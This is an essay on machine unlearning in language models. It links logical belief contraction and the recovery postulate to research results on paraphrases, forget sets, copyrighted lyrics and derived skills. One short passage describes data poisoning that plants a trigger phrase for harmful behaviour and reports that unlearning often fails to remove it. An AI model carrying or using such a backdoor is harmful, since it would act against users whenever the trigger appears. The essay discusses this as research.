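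## What else must go when a fact is forgotten

A model that knows that Paris is the capital of France and that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can infer that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. To remove that conclusion, a developer must also remove one of the two premises, because otherwise the model could derive it again. Logic alone doesn't determine which one to remove.

Removing a premise runs into the same difficulty. Yoon and colleagues asked whether a model that has to forget which city is the capital may still say that the tower is in the capital. If the model can also still say which city the tower is in, it should not, because a building stands in only one city and the two facts together reveal the capital. Any two of the three facts imply the third, so nobody can reliably remove just one of them.

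Suppose a developer has removed Edda Marlowe's own pages from a model, but the model still contains facts from other pages that she was born in the same house as her brother and that he was born in Ghent. To keep the model from inferring her birthplace, the developer must also remove one of these facts, even though her brother never asked to be forgotten.

### How logicians remove a belief

Logicians have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s. Their standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that contains everything that follows from it. Like language models, people don't draw every conclusion their beliefs allow. Because people fall short in this way, the philosopher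 Isaac Levi interprets the set as what someone is committed to believing.

Contraction removes a belief $a$ from $K$ without adding its opposite or anything else, which leaves a smaller set, $K\div a$. Somebody who contracts "Marlowe was born in Ghent" no longer has a view on whether she was born there. Replacing that belief with "Marlowe was born in Bruges" is a different change, called revision in AGM.

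In AGM, contracting a belief starts with finding the largest parts of $K$ that don't imply it. If the belief is that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital, one such part keeps the premise that Paris is the capital and drops the premise that the tower is in Paris, and another does the reverse. A selection rule picks the best of these parts, and the person keeps whatever the selected parts have in common. If the rule ranks these two equally, the person gives up both premises.

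Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the least useful first. Someone who has to choose between a law of nature and a single observation should generally keep the law. This helps less in the Paris example, where neither premise explains much. A language model doesn't come with a ranking of its facts, and AGM doesn't supply one, so somebody has to decide what matters more before the theory can be used to work out what to remove.

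### Adding the belief back

The most disputed rule in AGM is the recovery postulate:

$$K\subseteq (K\div a)+a$$

The plus sign means adding $a$ together with everything that then follows. If you remove a belief and later add it back, you should regain everything you lost with it. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016), in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, quote Gärdenfors calling this a reasonable requirement. It often is reasonable. For example, a person who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up where they started.

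The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a case where recovery gives the wrong result. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you the book is a novel, so you stop believing she had a child. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Under the postulate, you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only evidence for either was the novel.

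"Cleopatra had a child" doesn't imply that she had a son, so adding it can restore the belief that she had a son only if the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" survived the contraction. In general, whenever adding $a$ to a set of beliefs yields $b$, the set must already have contained "if $a$, then $b$".

AGM keeps such conditionals because it is designed to discard as little as possible. You once believed that Cleopatra had a son, and in the logic AGM uses, that belief implies the conditional. The conditional doesn't help to prove that she had a child, so you don't have to give it up.

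Critics object that the conditional rested on the same novel and should have been dropped with it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, you believe that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. You then learn something that makes you stop believing he is a criminal, so you must also stop believing he is a mass murderer. But the recovery postulate has you keep the conditional that if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer. If you later learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, you have to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

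In *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, Bonanno (2023) defends the recovery postulate by treating contraction as a supposition. $K\div a$ then contains what you believe now and would still believe if you supposed $a$ were false. When you drop the supposition, you return to your original beliefs. Bonanno allows that recovery is perhaps open to question if contraction means really changing your mind. The Cleopatra and George examples both involve a real change of mind, so this defence doesn't apply to them.

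Giving up recovery has its own drawback. One alternative, severe withdrawal, removes every belief that doesn't rank strictly above the one you are giving up. But then, for any two unrelated beliefs, removing at least one of them also removes the other. A scholar who stops believing that her car is outside the house might have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible way to contract logically closed beliefs without recovery is still an open problem. Garapa and colleagues mention a proposal to treat AGM and severe withdrawal as the two extremes, with any reasonable contraction somewhere in between.

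### Recovery and relearning

Deeb and Roger's unlearned models regained some facts after training on others. This seems analogous to recovery, in which a person regains lost beliefs when one of them returns, although these works on belief contraction don't discuss relearning in language models.

The mechanism must be different, though. In logic, the lost belief returns because a conditional links it to the belief that was added back, but no sensible conditional links the release of Pac-Man to the accession of a Spanish king. The shared inhibitor that Qian and colleagues proposed is a more likely explanation.

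A retrained model wouldn't generally satisfy the recovery postulate. If it had never trained on anything about Marlowe, teaching it that she was born in Ghent wouldn't also give it the name of her street. Recovery may be a sensible way for people changing their minds to avoid losing beliefs needlessly, but in an unlearned model it is usually evidence that the unlearning failed. The exception is when the recovered fact follows from the restored one together with data the model was allowed to keep.

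Models also do poorly at contraction when all the facts are in the prompt. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. All ten answered correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. Average accuracy was 93.1% when another candidate should now have won, but it fell to 46.7% when the same candidate also had the highest score and so was still the right choice. Accuracy in that case rose to 74.5% when the models wrote out a short reason before answering.

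This experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows little about most unlearning methods, which change the weights. It is more relevant to developers who just tell a model to act as if it had never learned a fact. Such a model may drop conclusions that still have other support.

### Paraphrases and implications

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested how far unlearning spreads from a fact to its paraphrases and consequences. In one part of their benchmark, they taught Llama 2 7B a set of facts, applied thirteen unlearning methods to some of them, and then asked related questions. For the fact that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, the questions could be like those below. The scores are ROUGE-L recall, out of 100.

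| Change to the question | Example | Retrained model | Thirteen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the person | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | 50 | 65–97 |
| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? | 50 | 82–97 |
| One further step | When is Prince Charles's son's birthday? | 49 | 82–99 |

The last question shows how narrow the right scope of forgetting can be. The model should no longer be able to answer it, but it may keep William's birthday, which it needs to answer other questions. The retrained model still scored about 50, probably because only the final stage of its training left out these facts, and its earlier training data had covered the royal family.

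Wang and colleagues' own method, PerMU, adds noise to the words that name a question's subject, so that the model can no longer identify the subject. It then trains the model towards the predictions it makes with this noise added. The resulting scores were still between 77 and 88.

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods erase only the exact wording of a fact, but some of their results don't fit this well. On questions about 10 of TOFU's invented authors, the model trained with gradient ascent scored 73 on the original wording and 46 on rephrased questions, compared with 40 and 36 for the retrained model. It had hardly forgotten the answers to the original questions, so there was little forgetting to spread to the rephrased ones. The researchers had adjusted each method's learning rate so that the models kept similar general ability, which may have kept the unlearning mild. The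 retrained model's scores for renamed and reversed questions are also identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.

In one example, after unlearning with a method called ULD, the model answered that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for travelogues. It gave the correct answer, French literature, when the question was rephrased.

### Requests that name the knowledge

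Most people who want a model to forget something have never seen its training data. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) therefore proposes letting regulators, businesses and users name the knowledge or ability they want removed. The developer would then find suitable examples, which needn't come from the original training data.

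Tan and Gong illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An imaginary car maker, Oudi, has retired its A1 sedan and wants CLIP to stop recognising it. The developer collects pictures of the A1 and tries to make CLIP forget the A1 while still recognising it as a car. Tan and Gong compare this to how people forget details but keep the general idea. They found that existing unlearning methods can be applied to such requests but could be improved.

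A hierarchy of concepts partly determines what a model should forget. If "pointer" comes under "dog", a request to forget pointers doesn't cover dogs in general. Facts about Paris don't form a hierarchy, and neither premise about the Eiffel Tower is a more general version of the other. Tan and Gong acknowledge that a request to forget a public figure doesn't specify whether the person's actions should be forgotten too. They also acknowledge that the field has no principled way to measure success, and their proposal has no retrained model to compare with.

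Yoon and colleagues add that even when the facts are drawn as a network of linked statements, somebody still has to decide how far along the links the forgetting should go.

### A novel and its fan fiction

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between the two kinds of request, and argue that tests designed for deleted data mislead people who want knowledge removed. They trained Llama 3 8B on twelve fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it forget one of the novels, which had come out after the model's original training. They used a membership inference score to check whether the model had also forgotten the fan fiction. It seemed to have forgotten sentences less when their activations were less similar to those for the novel.

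The model had also trained on the fan fiction, so a model retrained without the novel would still know those stories. Leaving them in place is the right response to a request about the novel's text, though it may worry anyone who thinks that forgetting a novel should include its characters and setting.

Their main experiment looks for such sentences automatically:

1. They train a copy of the original model a little more on the forget set.
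2. They generate sentences that the copy finds likely, and repeatedly rephrase them to move their activations away from those of the forget set.
3. They keep a sentence only if the extra training made it clearly more probable, which they take to mean that a model can learn it from the forget set.
4. They score the unlearned model on 100 of these sentences and on the forget set, using the same test, and compare the results.

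They did this with three models, two unlearning methods and three forget sets: the novel, toxic comments, and biology texts from WMDP. Seven tests on each of the 18 unlearned models gave 126 comparisons. In 77 of them, or 61.1%, the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation, usually because the new sentences seemed less forgotten. Differences this large were most common for the novel, in 38 of its 42 comparisons, compared with 22 for biology and 17 for the toxic comments.

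The scores depended on which sentences the researchers used, but the reason is less clear. A language model wrote the new sentences, and Jia and colleagues discarded any that the original model found too unlikely. Such text might score as more familiar even in a model that had never trained on the novel. Training on one fantasy novel also makes other fantasy prose more probable, and the model could legitimately have learned the genre from the eleven retained novels. Scoring a retrained model in the same way would have helped to separate these effects from knowledge of the novel. Jia and colleagues left out that comparison because retraining takes too much computation in practice, though here they would only have had to repeat the final stage of training without one book.

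### Choosing what to forget

When someone asks a developer to stop a model reciting a song, the developer still has to choose a forget set, the training text the model should forget. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, looked for traces of songs in large collections of training text. In one collection, matching five-word sequences covered 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The song's words appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched a collection of text that predates the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

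Jha and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They divided each work into short passages and counted a passage as extractable if the model, given the first 100 characters, had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing the next 100 exactly. They then set the task of suppressing 50 works and compared ways of choosing the forget set. One was an ordinary keyword search of the training text. Another had an unfair advantage because it used the passages on which they would test the model.

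The table shows the average drop in the number of extractable passages across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens.

| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
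| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% |

With the same search results as the forget set, one method produced almost no forgetting and another produced almost complete forgetting, so a forget set can't be judged apart from the method that uses it. No combination of forget set and method was selective. Even when the developer knew exactly which passages to suppress, the models also stopped reciting most of the works nobody had asked about.

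Jha and colleagues suspect that different works depend on some of the same training text. The models may instead have learned to stop reciting in general. UNDIAL's results fit this second explanation. When used with the test passages, it left the average score on six general ability tests unchanged and lowered the score on factual questions about the songs and books, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, by only 2.6 points. A company worried about copyright might not mind losing the other lyrics, but it has less reason to want the books gone, since most of them came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly out-of-copyright works.

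### Skills that came from the forget set

Sometimes the most valuable thing a model learns from its forget set is a general skill that isn't in any of the examples. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions generated by another company's model. The trained model gets better at mathematics in general. The owner of the solutions then demands that the company unlearn them.

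If the company made its model refuse the problems in the forget set, a test that used only those problems would show perfect forgetting. But the model would keep its improved skill, which is a derived capability. Yoon and colleagues therefore want to test unlearned models on new problems and compare them with a retrained model. Suppose the original model solves 80% of new problems and the retrained model solves 60%. An unlearned model that still solves 80% has kept what it gained from the solutions, while one that solves 40% has also lost skill that came from legitimate data.

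The company's customers would probably prefer the model that solves 80%. Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping the skill may be useful, but say that a method designed to keep it isn't unlearning. That seems right for this request, since the skill is what the company gained by using the solutions without permission. The company can teach the model mathematics again from solutions it has a right to use.

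Data poisoning is easier to judge because nobody wants to keep the behaviour it produces. An attacker adds a few examples to the training data so that a certain phrase later triggers harmful behaviour. The behaviour extends beyond those examples, just as the mathematical skill does, and a model retrained without them wouldn't have it. In experiments that Yoon and colleagues cite, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

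### What each view would remove

If unlearning means restoration or matching a retrained model, the retained data determine what else the model loses. The company's model loses whatever skill the stolen solutions gave it. The model that knows about Marlowe's brother and the shared house keeps both facts, and may still infer from them that she was born in Ghent.

If controlling the outputs is enough, the developer can keep both facts and block only the conclusion. Outputs don't have to include everything that follows from them, so this view avoids the choice a person must make under AGM. But blocking the conclusion protects little, because a user can ask who was born in the same house as Marlowe, then ask where her brother was born, and draw the conclusion themselves. Under this view, the company can also keep its model's mathematical skill, unless somebody lists that skill among the things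 to suppress.

Erasure is the most demanding standard for Marlowe's birthplace. If the model must neither store the fact nor be able to derive it, it must also lose one of the two supporting facts. For the stolen solutions, it is unclear what erasure requires, because the weights could lose every solution and keep the skill. Someone has to decide whether the skill counts as part of the knowledge.

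In Marlowe's case, the choice between the two facts is easy because only the shared house is a fact about her as well as her brother. Removing that fact would protect her and leave the model able to answer questions about where he was born.
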